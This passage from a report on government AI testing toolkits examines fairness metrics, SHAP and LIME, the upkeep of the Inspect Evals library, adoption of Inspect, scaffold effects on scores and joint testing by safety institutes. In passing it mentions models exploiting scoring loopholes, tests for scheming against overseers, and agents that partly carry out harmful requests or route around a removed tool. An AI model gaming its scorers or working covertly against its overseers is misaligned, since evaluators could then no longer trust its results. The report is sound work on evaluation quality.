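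The rule can also fail a model that makes no mistakes. If 50 people in one group and 35 in the other would repay, and the bank approves exactly those people, the ratio is 0.7. Some people would still call that result unfair, perhaps because past discrimination explains why fewer people in the second group can repay. Software can't settle that disagreement. According to an early Veritas document from 2020, the right choice of fairness measure depends on context and has no universally accepted answer.

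Small samples cause another problem, because a single decision can change the result. If each group has ten applicants and five in the first are approved, the test passes with four approvals in the second group, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and fails with three, a ratio of 0.6.

Kaye and Dixon also describe "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair to each broad group but treats people in a particular combination of groups badly. For example, a model might approve 60 of 100 Black men, 60 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black women and 40 of 100 white men. Black and white applicants would both have a 50% approval rate, and so would men and women, so comparing by race or sex alone would give a perfect ratio of 1. But Black women's approval rate would be only two-thirds of Black men's.

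These examples are a stronger argument against using one metric with one borrowed threshold than against toolkits. AI Verify's software displays a list of fairness metrics, and a user who checked several could spot the gap between good payers in the first example. But the list could also let someone who wanted a pass choose whichever metric looked best.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, or features. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. Each feature's share is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be introduced.

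Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score of 0.3 with no information about her, 0.5 with only her income, 0.4 with only her savings, and 0.8 with both. Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.3. Savings add 0.1 or 0.3, so their share is 0.2. The shares add up to 0.5, the difference between 0.3 and 0.8.

SHAP's arithmetic is sound but easy to misread. Someone told that savings contributed 0.2 might expect the score to be 0.6 if the model were not given savings as an input, but it would be 0.5. Part of the score depends on income and savings together, and SHAP splits that part between them without showing that it exists. The result also depends on which inputs the developer counts as separate features. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately say what its numbers meant, and some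 trusted it because it was popular.

LIME explains a model's output for one case by making many slightly altered copies of the case, running them through the model and fitting a simple formula to the results. Because it alters the copies at random, a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate its results.

Both methods normally explain one decision at a time. AI Verify's plugin used SHAP more ambitiously, to show how features affect a model's predictions overall. "Faulty" is still a strong word for a method that is useful to people who know its limits, and many firms were using SHAP before any government recommended it. In a 2020 study of 30 organisations, Shapley values were the most common way to measure the importance of features. Including SHAP in a toolkit probably changed little for those firms. The bigger risk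 is to firms with no testing staff, which free toolkits are supposed to help and which are most likely to misunderstand a SHAP chart.

### What Singapore's toolkits compute

AI Verify's framework has 11 principles, but in the version that Kaye and Dixon reviewed, the software measured only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. The fairness plugin compares a classifier's results between groups. The robustness plugins add noise to the data or corrupt images to test whether the model still works. The other principles rely on process checks.

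AI Verify assesses safety mostly through process checks. A firm could pass every safety check by showing that it had assessed its risks and recorded who was responsible for them, without the software testing whether the product was dangerous. The checks still have some value, since a firm that has to name a responsible person may discover that it has none. But the result describes the firm's procedures, and a customer could easily mistake it for a measurement of the product.

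Veritas is narrower. Its original uses were credit scoring, marketing, insurance underwriting and fraud detection. The code checks fairness and transparency, while the regulator's other two principles, ethics and accountability, are assessed in writing.

Singapore started with a catalogue of recommended tests for language models in October 2023. It included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a common misconception, and the Bias Benchmark for QA, which tests for social stereotypes in answers. It also listed Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, insults and threats. Project Moonshot followed seven months later and runs similar question sets.

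| Toolkit | What the software produces | What the firm must judge or document | Examples of what no score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify (2023) | Fairness metrics, resistance to noise and image corruption, SHAP values | Safety, security, transparency, data governance, human oversight | Whether the product is safe or secure |
| Veritas | Fairness and transparency results for financial models | Ethics and accountability | Risks outside the regulator's four principles, such as security |
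| Moonshot | Scores on question sets, results of red teaming | Which tests suit the product | What users do with the answers |

Singapore's catalogue warned that "imprecise or faulty benchmarks" could leave developers unaware of critical weaknesses, that tests of language models tended to be Western-centric, and that including a test did not mean endorsing its reliability. It also proposed a baseline set of tests for language models before release, with tests for extreme risks only for the most advanced models. This seems sensible for a small firm, but it relies on someone else having tested the advanced model that the firm builds on.

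Some things go unmeasured because firms lack the data or system access that a test needs. Measuring fairness between racial groups requires knowing applicants' race, which many firms do not record and some privacy laws discourage collecting. Some fairness tools also work poorly on systems that firms buy from vendors and cannot inspect. A small company that rents a language model may therefore be unable to run the test it most needs.

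Nearly all test software also leaves out what happens when people use a system in its normal setting. Elham Tabassi of NIST, whom Hendrix quotes, said that most evaluations move a system from its setting into a laboratory, and that this would not be enough to understand how AI affects its users. For example, a toolkit that tests whether a medical chatbot answers correctly cannot measure whether a frightened patient understands the answer.

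### What Inspect Evals covers

The UK AI Security Institute's test library, *Inspect Evals*, focuses less on bias than Singapore's early toolkits did. It lists just over 100 tests, including 14 on coding, ten on cybersecurity and six on scheming (a model secretly working against the people overseeing it). Only two tests are listed under "Bias", although another on stereotypes is under "Safeguards".

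A firm that used only AI Verify in 2023 would have measured fairness and missed dangerous capabilities, while a firm that uses only Inspect Evals, the British toolkit, could test for dangerous capabilities and largely miss fairness. Neither government chose the wrong subjects, because they were worried about different products. But a lender that picked Inspect Evals for its good reputation would find little in it about lending.

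Britain's Inspect Evals and Singapore's list both include TruthfulQA and the Bias Benchmark for QA, so a British firm and a Singaporean one could use different official software and still ask a model the same questions.

The name of a test can also suggest more than the library includes. Its version of a situational awareness test, which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, has five of the original 16 tasks. A version of a test on replicating research papers carries a warning that it is unfinished. The original publisher of a set of 12,500 mathematics problems had the data taken down over copyright. These notes are public, but someone who sees only a score in a sales document won't see them.

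### Errors and upkeep in Inspect Evals

Most tests in Inspect Evals began as researchers' own code, which volunteers rewrote to run on Inspect. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintained the library, describe this process in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. A project manager supervised five to ten volunteers for five weeks. Each volunteer first wrote a plan, then checked another's work. Reviewers read the logs to make sure a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model look incapable.

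Contributors also had to run a leading model and get within 5% of the published result. Larger differences were fairly common, because the original researchers often did not publish settings such as the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. To save money, contributors often ran only 10–20% of a test, or as much as $100 would pay for.

A sample that small is a weak check. Suppose a test has 500 questions, a published score of 70%, and a permitted difference of five percentage points. A contributor who runs 50 random questions with a perfect copy of the test will pass only about 58% of the time. With a faulty copy that lowers the true score to 65%, the contributor will pass about 44% of the time. The check would catch a badly wrong copy, but it barely distinguishes a perfect copy from a slightly faulty one.

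Matching the published result also preserves any mistakes in the original test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a popular coding test, are broken. Some reject correct programs for not following details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accept incomplete programs. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a scorer that accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.

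Users of Inspect Evals found problems with its tests. In September 2025, six staff of the UK AI Security Institute and two from its American counterpart, CAISI, sent feedback to Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that then ran the library. According to Arcadia Impact's funding request, *Inspect Evals*, some tests crashed. Others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or a model exploited a loophole in the scoring. An update to an outside software library stopped some tests entirely, and such updates could also change a test's behavior unnoticed. Users did not fully trust the code, so they checked it themselves, duplicating work that a shared library was supposed to save.

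Arcadia Impact had an obvious reason to emphasise problems in the request, but it also included glowing testimonials from users. The staffing it described was strikingly thin for software that governments were using to test new models before release. It had asked the British government to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got funding for 1.2, less than it had before. It expected to have under two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports promptly. Private donors then covered the $50,000 gap.

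Generality Labs now maintains the library. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* states that the library no longer accepts code for new tests, so authors must keep new tests elsewhere and list them in the register. A language model reviews changes to existing tests, and then a person does. Under the earlier rules, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a report on whether a new test measured what its name implied, and an analysis of what each model did during the run. The guide now recommends these checks but does not enforce them. As a result, the maintainers can probably look after the existing tests better, but the quality of newly listed tests depends more on their authors.

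The Inspect Evals library is active, having gone from version 0.22.0 in late September 2026 to 0.30.0 on 23 November. Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a fault to send logs that demonstrate it, so that the maintainers can judge how serious it is.

Frequent corrections to a test can change a score even when the model stays the same. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a test made from machine-learning competitions. On 19 February 2026, the maintainers removed a competition about recognising whale calls because its data was no longer available. A week later, they raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. A firm that tested its old model before these changes and its new model afterwards might credit the new model with an improvement that came from the extra time.

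Every test in Inspect Evals carries a version such as 3-A. According to its *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could make results incomparable with earlier ones, and the letter changes when users have to run the test differently. To compare a new model with an old one after the number changes, a firm can retest the old model on the new version or test the new model on the old version. Keeping the old version takes less work if the firm has many past results, but it leaves that version's mistakes in place.

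The harness that runs the tests has faults too, and these can affect many tests at once. In Inspect's release of 31 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute fixed a fault that had cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models. Truncated answers can make a model look less capable than it is on any test. The institute's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect now distinguishes wrong answers from broken runs, such as those caused by a failed connection or a bug in the scoring code.

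Even experts need to read the records of their tests. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe reviewing 6,390 records of the institute's own tests. They found models refusing to do the task and problems with tool use, either of which can make a score misleading. A firm that runs one command and reports only the final score would miss both problems.

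### One mistake, one correction

Abbas and colleagues warned that a central library could become a single point of failure, spread its errors to everyone who uses it and create "evaluation monocultures" that miss important capabilities. Arcadia Impact reports that CAISI built its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skills, from the copy in Inspect Evals. A mistake in that copy could have affected two governments' judgments of the same model, and their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation.

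But shared code also makes mistakes easier to find. Suppose 100 firms each write their own copy of a test, and each copy has a 10% chance of a serious error. About ten firms will get wrong results, and if each has a 5% chance of noticing its error in any year, it will take 20 years on average to do so. If all 100 firms instead use one shared copy with the same 10% chance of an error, either all of them will get wrong results or none will. If the shared copy does have an error and each firm still has a 5% chance of noticing it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will within a year, and the maintainers can then correct the test for everyone.

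When one firm reports an error in an open toolkit, the correction can help every firm that uses it. This is the best argument for open toolkits that the reviews of their code support, and it partly answers the worry about shared blind spots. But error reporting works only if firms notice errors independently, report them and install the corrections. It works much better for a test that crashes than for one that gives a plausible but wrong score. It doesn't help with subjects the library leaves out, because a missing test produces no log to send in.

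A shared toolkit also helps weak testers more than strong ones. Experts at government institutes read the logs and report faults, and a firm with no testing staff, which could not have checked the code itself, gets the corrected version for free. This is a plausible way for a toolkit to raise baseline quality, provided that someone keeps paying the maintainers.

### Whether anyone tested the tools

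A toolkit's code can be correct without improving anyone's product. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined how researchers had evaluated tools meant to make AI development more responsible. They found 243 such tools in late 2022, removed 98 that were unavailable or did not fit their definition, and chose 27 of the rest to cover a wide range of types. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits. They analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of the 27 tools.

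Most of the evaluations examined usability. Researchers typically watched a few people try a tool in a laboratory, or interviewed them about it, to see whether they could use it and understand the results. Few researchers examined whether the tool was effective, which Berman and colleagues define as causing the change its makers want. A fairness toolkit with charts that data scientists find clear could do very well in a usability study even if none of them ever changed a model because of it.

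The study is limited evidence about government toolkits. Berman and colleagues picked the 27 tools for variety, so their percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole field. Companies made 15 of the tools, and academics, civil society groups and partnerships made the other 12, so none was classed as a government's own. The search also ended before Singapore published AI Verify's source code and long before Inspect came out. Still, there is little reason to think governments have been more thorough. No comparable review seems to have followed, and later work such as OpenAI's has examined whether tests are correct rather than how they affect the firms that use them.

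Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that judges the evidence for teaching methods. They admit that AI tools are harder to study. An experiment usually assumes that the thing under study stays the same, which isn't true of a library that releases a new version every week or so. Researchers could get around this by using one version throughout a trial, but that version would be out of date by the end.

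Without such studies, a toolkit's contents show what a firm could measure with it but little about what the firm does. For example, a bank and a start-up could run the same AI Verify tests, none of which covers security. That gap would not matter to the bank if it already pays specialists to attack its systems, but it would matter a great deal to the start-up if it took the finished report as proof that its product was secure.

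## Who uses the toolkits

Inspect has a much fuller public record of use than any other government toolkit. Most of its known users were already testing AI systems, and many run tests they wrote themselves. The evidence for the other toolkits is mainly lists of participants, which show interest more than use.

### Downloads and contributors

Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* lists 1,939,719 downloads of Inspect in one month in the summer of 2025. This figure does not show how many people used Inspect or how many evaluations they ran. Many software teams have servers that reinstall every package whenever someone changes the team's code. A server that did this 100 times a day would account for 3,000 downloads a month, so about 650 such servers would explain the whole figure. Frequent releases also add to the total, since many users download each new version. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai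 0.3.224* (2026) dates from 20 May and version 0.3.271 from 26 September, a new version number about every three days. Downloads can also understate use, because someone who installs Inspect once can run thousands of tests.

Contributor counts are better evidence of use, because people usually have to understand software before they can improve it. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 155 accounts that had proposed a change to Inspect's code. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute counted more than 240 contributors. The definitions differ, but the counts suggest that the group grew considerably in ten months.

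However, three accounts had made 1,000 of the 1,613 proposals by August 2025, and two of them appear to belong to J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect. Some of the other contributors may have fixed only a single typo, and many people who run tests never contribute code.

Automated counts can also be wrong. The same listing shows no other code repositories that depend on Inspect, although Inspect Evals had depended on it since 2024.

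### Apollo Research and METR

The UK institute's account of Apollo Research's move to Inspect is mostly accurate but slightly too flattering. The institute quotes Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", but in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that phrase refers to features Apollo expected Inspect to add later, such as secure environments for testing agents. The announcement, which predates the institute's name change in February 2025, does confirm the three-month trial and the decision to build all new tests on Inspect.

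Apollo had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own harness. It expected to spend weeks moving its old tests to Inspect, and it worried about losing control of design decisions and waiting longer for new features. But it also saw some homogenization as a reason to adopt Inspect, because converting its tests for partners who used different software had been painful. It hoped evaluators would converge on Inspect as the default for sharing tests. In Farrell and Saloner's model of standards, each firm likewise gains more from switching if it expects others to switch.

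METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed its own harness, Vivaria, in 2023. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) listed several things only Vivaria could do, such as returning to an earlier point in an agent's run, changing the settings and continuing from there. METR later chose Inspect anyway. On its project page, *Vivaria*, METR now recommends Inspect for new work and says it is adding fewer features to Vivaria. The UK institute quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to the organisation's evaluations. METR's *Hawk*, a platform for running Inspect tests on many cloud computers at once, supports this.

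METR also checked whether the move changed its results. Its best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) compared five models on its original tasks using both harnesses:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
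| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than these differences. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which suggests that the prompts and tools around a model affected its performance. On METR's newer set of tasks, the three models it tested in both harnesses performed very similarly in each. If every evaluator had used Inspect on the original tasks, their scores for o3 would have agreed more closely, but they might all have been too low.

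### Replacement or new testing

Apollo and METR both replaced a harness they already had, so neither case shows that Inspect raised baseline quality.

Government testers are a less clear case. The UK institute reports that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them. One is America's CAISI, which used an agent that comes with Inspect to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that require taking actions (CAISI, 2026). CAISI exists partly to test models, so without Inspect it would presumably have found or written another harness. But Inspect may have let it start sooner, particularly because a new government team has so much else to build.

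Evidence that the toolkits have brought newcomers to testing is mostly anecdotal. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, wrote that making Inspect open source had significantly lowered barriers to entry, but gave no figures. Apollo described Inspect as the default for many independent researchers. In a testimonial that Arcadia Impact collected, a member of the UK institute's staff said the examples in Inspect Evals were especially useful to people getting started. Inspect has therefore probably helped some individuals begin testing. There seems to be no public account of a company that tested nothing until it got Inspect, which would be the most direct kind of evidence about baseline quality.

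### What AI developers report

The largest AI developers publish reports, often called model cards or system cards, on the safety testing of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what eight developers had disclosed by November 2025, when Inspect had been free for 18 months. Inspect appears only in the entry for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba list no tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks. These companies may have run tests privately, but free software was not enough to get them to publish any.

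Mentions in these reports are an unreliable record of which toolkits companies use. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, the company used Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and Grok 4 solved 43% of them without hints. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published three months later, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) report scores of 39% and 53% on the same test, but neither names the software used to run it. It isn't clear whether xAI had changed its software or just left out the detail.

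The Grok 4.20 report also describes an audit of the model's behaviour that used an internal tool built from Petri, an Anthropic framework. The UK AI Security Institute lists Petri among the extensions to Inspect, so xAI may have used Inspect indirectly, though the report's description of the audit does not mention it.

By August 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported different hacking tests, which xAI ran with the "Grok Build harness". This harness is the program that lets the model use tools and take actions, not testing software like Inspect. Grok Build could in principle run inside Inspect, so searching for the word "harness" would mislead readers about which testing software xAI uses.

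Anthropic also uses more than one testing framework. It built Petri to work with Inspect, but some headline results in its 2026 system card depend on internal frameworks, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Simula adds that similar practices are common among leading developers. At these companies, at least, Inspect seems to supplement private software more than replace it.

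### Compared with other harnesses

Free harnesses existed before governments released any. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has published its Language Model Evaluation Harness since 2020. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere, have used the harness. It also ran the tests behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public ranking of models on the website Hugging Face.

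The table compares the two on GitHub, the site that hosts their code. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a user's own copy of the code. The 2025 figures come from Ecosyste.ms, and the 2026 figures come from the UK institute and Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*.

| | Inspect | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | May 2024 | August 2020 |
| Stars, around 1 September 2025 | 1,281 | 9,961 |
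| Forks, around 1 September 2025 | 286 | 2,670 |
| Contributors, 2026 | More than 240 (June) | 391 (April) |

EleutherAI's harness had nearly eight times as many stars as Inspect, partly because it is older, but it had also gained about twice as many per month since its release. Inspect attracted about ten contributors a month, compared with six for EleutherAI's harness. EleutherAI's harness may therefore have a wider but less involved audience than Inspect.

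Inspect and EleutherAI's harness also suit different work. *EvalSense* (2026), which presents a framework for designing tests for particular fields, describes EleutherAI's harness as mainly a way to run standard benchmarks. The framework is built on Inspect because of features such as detailed logs and support for agents. A team could reasonably use EleutherAI's harness to compare general knowledge and Inspect to test whether an agent can break into a computer.

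Inspect has not replaced the alternatives. EleutherAI released *lm-eval 0.4.12* in May 2026, and Stanford CRFM released *crfm-helm 0.5.16*, a version of its HELM harness, in April. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, found 57 harnesses with at least 500 stars and signs of activity in the previous year. Some of these test image models or other kinds of AI, so not all of them compete with Inspect, but evaluators are still far from all using one program.

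The choice of harness can affect the quality of testing. Zhao and colleagues found that only 23% of the 57 harnesses calculate how uncertain a score is. A firm that picks one of the others could easily mistake random variation in two models' scores for a real difference between them. Some uniformity could help inexperienced testers if a government toolkit steers them to a harness that reports uncertainty.

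Results from different harnesses are still hard to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) notes that EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect store results in incompatible formats, and offers a common format that people can convert them to. This would provide some of the comparability governments wanted without anyone having to change harness.

### Sharing a harness but not the tests

Organisations that use Inspect often write their own tests. METR brought its own tasks, which now number 228. CAISI developed two of the tests in its DeepSeek evaluation, CTF-Archive-Diamond for hacking and PortBench for software engineering, and has kept PortBench private. *BenchMarker* (2026) instead uses Inspect to look for flaws in other people's multiple-choice tests, such as questions that a model can answer by a shortcut.

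Users of Inspect Evals, the shared test library, don't always treat it as their main test. Arcadia Impact reports that some run it to check that their testing setup works with a new model before the main testing starts. Others use it to check a surprising result, or modify its tests for their own research. A mistake in the library could still mislead these users, but the library wouldn't determine everything they look for.

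AI developers share many tests, but mostly not because of a government toolkit. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all use virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The first three also use questions from LAB-Bench, which another nonprofit, FutureHouse, wrote to test laboratory skills. These companies might share blind spots about biological risk even if none had ever installed Inspect. Several also use private tests. Anthropic, for example, had 23 unpublished hacking challenges developed with the security company Irregular.

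Metrics vary even among Inspect's users. METR converts its results into minutes or hours of human work. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. On its scale, a model with a 200-point lead has three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define their own thresholds.

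So far, Inspect has made the harness more uniform among expert evaluators, but there is much less sign that their tests, metrics or thresholds have become more uniform. This evidence comes from organisations that have the resources to write their own tests. A small firm that installs Inspect and runs the tests already in its library would be more likely to use the same tests as everyone else, but such firms rarely publish what they do.

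Records of use show that a toolkit has spread, but not whether testing got better or worse. When Apollo switched to Inspect, it expected the toolkit to help it "build better evals faster", but that expectation isn't evidence that it did.

### AI Verify, Moonshot, Veritas and Dioptra

There is much less evidence that organisations use the other toolkits. The ten organisations that had tried AI Verify or commented on it by its launch, and the 31 members of the Veritas consortium, may no longer run the software, or may never have run it on a real product. No outside organisation seems to have announced that it replaced its own harness with Project Moonshot or Dioptra, as Apollo and METR did with Inspect. The Future of Life Institute's summary does not mention any of these four toolkits in its entries for the eight developers.

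Part of the difference is probably that Inspect's use is more visible. Many of its users are researchers, who publish their methods and know how to contribute code. A bank that runs Veritas on its credit model has little reason to announce it, and some reason not to if the results might show that the model treats groups of customers unequally. Even if the bank used the toolkit every week, the only public trace could be a download.

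Apollo switched to Inspect partly because it expected the developers to keep maintaining the software for at least a few years. During its trial, they often gave good answers within minutes or hours and added many requested features by the next morning. Banks have less reason to expect such support for Veritas, which has had no known release since June 2023.

Legal pressure explains little of the difference so far, because all these toolkits are optional. Such pressure should favor Veritas, which comes from the regulator of the banks it is meant for. But a bank can follow the regulator's principles with its own code, so the regulator might improve the bank's testing even if the bank doesn't use the toolkit. Inspect spread among evaluators without any legal requirement, largely because it saved them work.

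## Controlled comparisons of testing software and public tests

Shared testing software makes results more comparable only if differences in software were distorting them. Researchers can check this by giving the same model the same questions in different software. They can also estimate how much publishing a test inflates scores by comparing a model's results on public questions with its results on similar ones it cannot have seen. Both kinds of experiment compare only scores, so they can show how much a shared public test might help or mislead, but not whether any firm tests better or worse because of one.

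### The program around the model

Much recent work is about agents, models that use tools and take many steps to finish a task. An agent needs a scaffold, a program that gives the model its tools, feeds back the results and controls when the run ends. Many researchers also call this program a harness, but it is separate from testing software like Inspect. Inspect includes its own agents, so anyone who uses it unchanged also adopts its scaffold.

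The scaffold can greatly change a model's score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as real progress between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a larger gap on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. At the second level of difficulty, one of Anthropic's Opus models answered 84% of questions correctly in its best scaffold and 56% in its worst.

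*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports contrary evidence from an October experiment in which three models attempted 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold had a single tool and a 30-second limit per command, while the other two had extra tools for reading and editing files. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a model solved a task. The choice of model explained 2.7%, and the task itself 32%.

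These results conflict less than they seem to. If a model solved 55% of tasks in one scaffold and 45% in another, that gap would account for only 1% of the variance in individual results, because most of the variance comes from some tasks being much harder than others. So 0.3% is compatible with gaps of several points, and one of the three models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. The bigger figures also come from papers that emphasise the largest gap they found, so they are a poor guide to the typical gap. Switching between competent scaffolds probably moves a score by a few points usually and by much more occasionally.

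Scaffolds can also change which model scores highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. Both estimates are uncertain, and the second could plausibly range from almost zero to 0.58. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which covered six models, found that a scaffold's effect also depended on the safety test, so no fixed adjustment could correct for it.

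If every evaluator used the same scaffold, these differences would disappear from the results, but the scores could still be misleading. A government that tested Claude Opus 4.5 only in the standard scaffold would have underestimated its score in Claude Code by almost ten points. An underestimate like this matters most when the test is for a dangerous capability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several scaffolds if the aim is to learn about the model, and the scaffold that customers will use if the aim is to learn about a product.

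### Three institutes test one model

Government testers had the same problem with much simpler tests. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. They used Inspect and Moonshot, partly to learn how the two toolkits could work together.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that three institutes got different scores for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's institute got 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes had even used the same eight examples.

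The institutes then exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the testing setup had caused about 60% of the errors in its first run.

This is good evidence that common software could make results more comparable. But the institutes found the fault because their results differed. If all three had started with Singapore's settings, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90% and had no reason to look further. A shared harness works best when someone occasionally checks it against a different one, as METR did when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect.

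The second test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. It gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. Here the institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts:

| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
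| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The American institute had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was more than nine points higher than Britain's. None of the three scores is wrong, but Britain's shows roughly what the model does with little help, while the American score shows what it can do with more. Using the same harness would not have closed this gap, because the institutes could still have written different prompts. Evaluators who want comparable scores also have to agree on the prompt, or at least publish it.

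### Language models as judges

In two later exercises, the most striking differences came from scoring. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran all the tests on Moonshot, so the harness, models and settings were the same for every language. A third language model classified each response as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the classifications.

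The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the most disagreement in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15%). For comparison, the two models' average scores were only about 11 points apart. Chance variation between runs was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because the institute got fairly consistent results when it repeated some tests in English and Japanese.

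The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the amount of detail seemed to endorse the idea.

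Judging agents is even harder. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which Singapore's institute used Moonshot to test two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Each agent got 156 tasks per language. One judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23–41%. Some agents started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask the user a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

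The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. If every evaluator used the same judge, their scores would be easier to compare, but all of them could overlook the same unsafe behaviour, even if each wrote its own questions. Human reviewers were also an imperfect standard, because they sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious, such as one that involved sending a patient's personal data to a doctor.

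Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up by jointly evaluating how agents leak data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them. They did this partly because automated and human judgments had been inconsistent with each other.

### Changing one setting at a time

The British institute led the other half of the third exercise, on hacking. With testers from the EU's AI Office and Australia, it ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode, the second of which had 79 easier tasks. The testers agreed on a baseline with ten attempts per task and the same tools, limits and temperature (how random the model's answers are). Each team then changed only one of these settings.

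Most changes had little effect. Neither using two alternative prompts nor removing one of the agent's tools made a statistically significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process and write barely helped. But removing the tool was a mild change, because the underlying program stayed on the computer and the agents soon found another way to run it. The exercise also covered only two models and two new prompts, and Seah and colleagues warn that the margins of error are wide. It is therefore weak evidence that prompts don't matter, especially since the SQuAD2.0 scores differed so much.

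Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but hardly changed Model F's. (The list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models.) One likely reason is that Model F's other settings already stopped it from choosing very improbable words. Using the same temperature for both models would therefore have put one of them at a disadvantage.

The testers also found faults that no choice of settings would have fixed. A search of the logs found signs of a problem with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents couldn't download a file that a person could open in a web browser, and both models failed all ten times. A better agent could have worked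 around many of these faults, so they probably made weak models look weaker than they were. The teams also shared CAISI's implementation of Cybench, so an error in it would have affected all their results.

### What the network standardised

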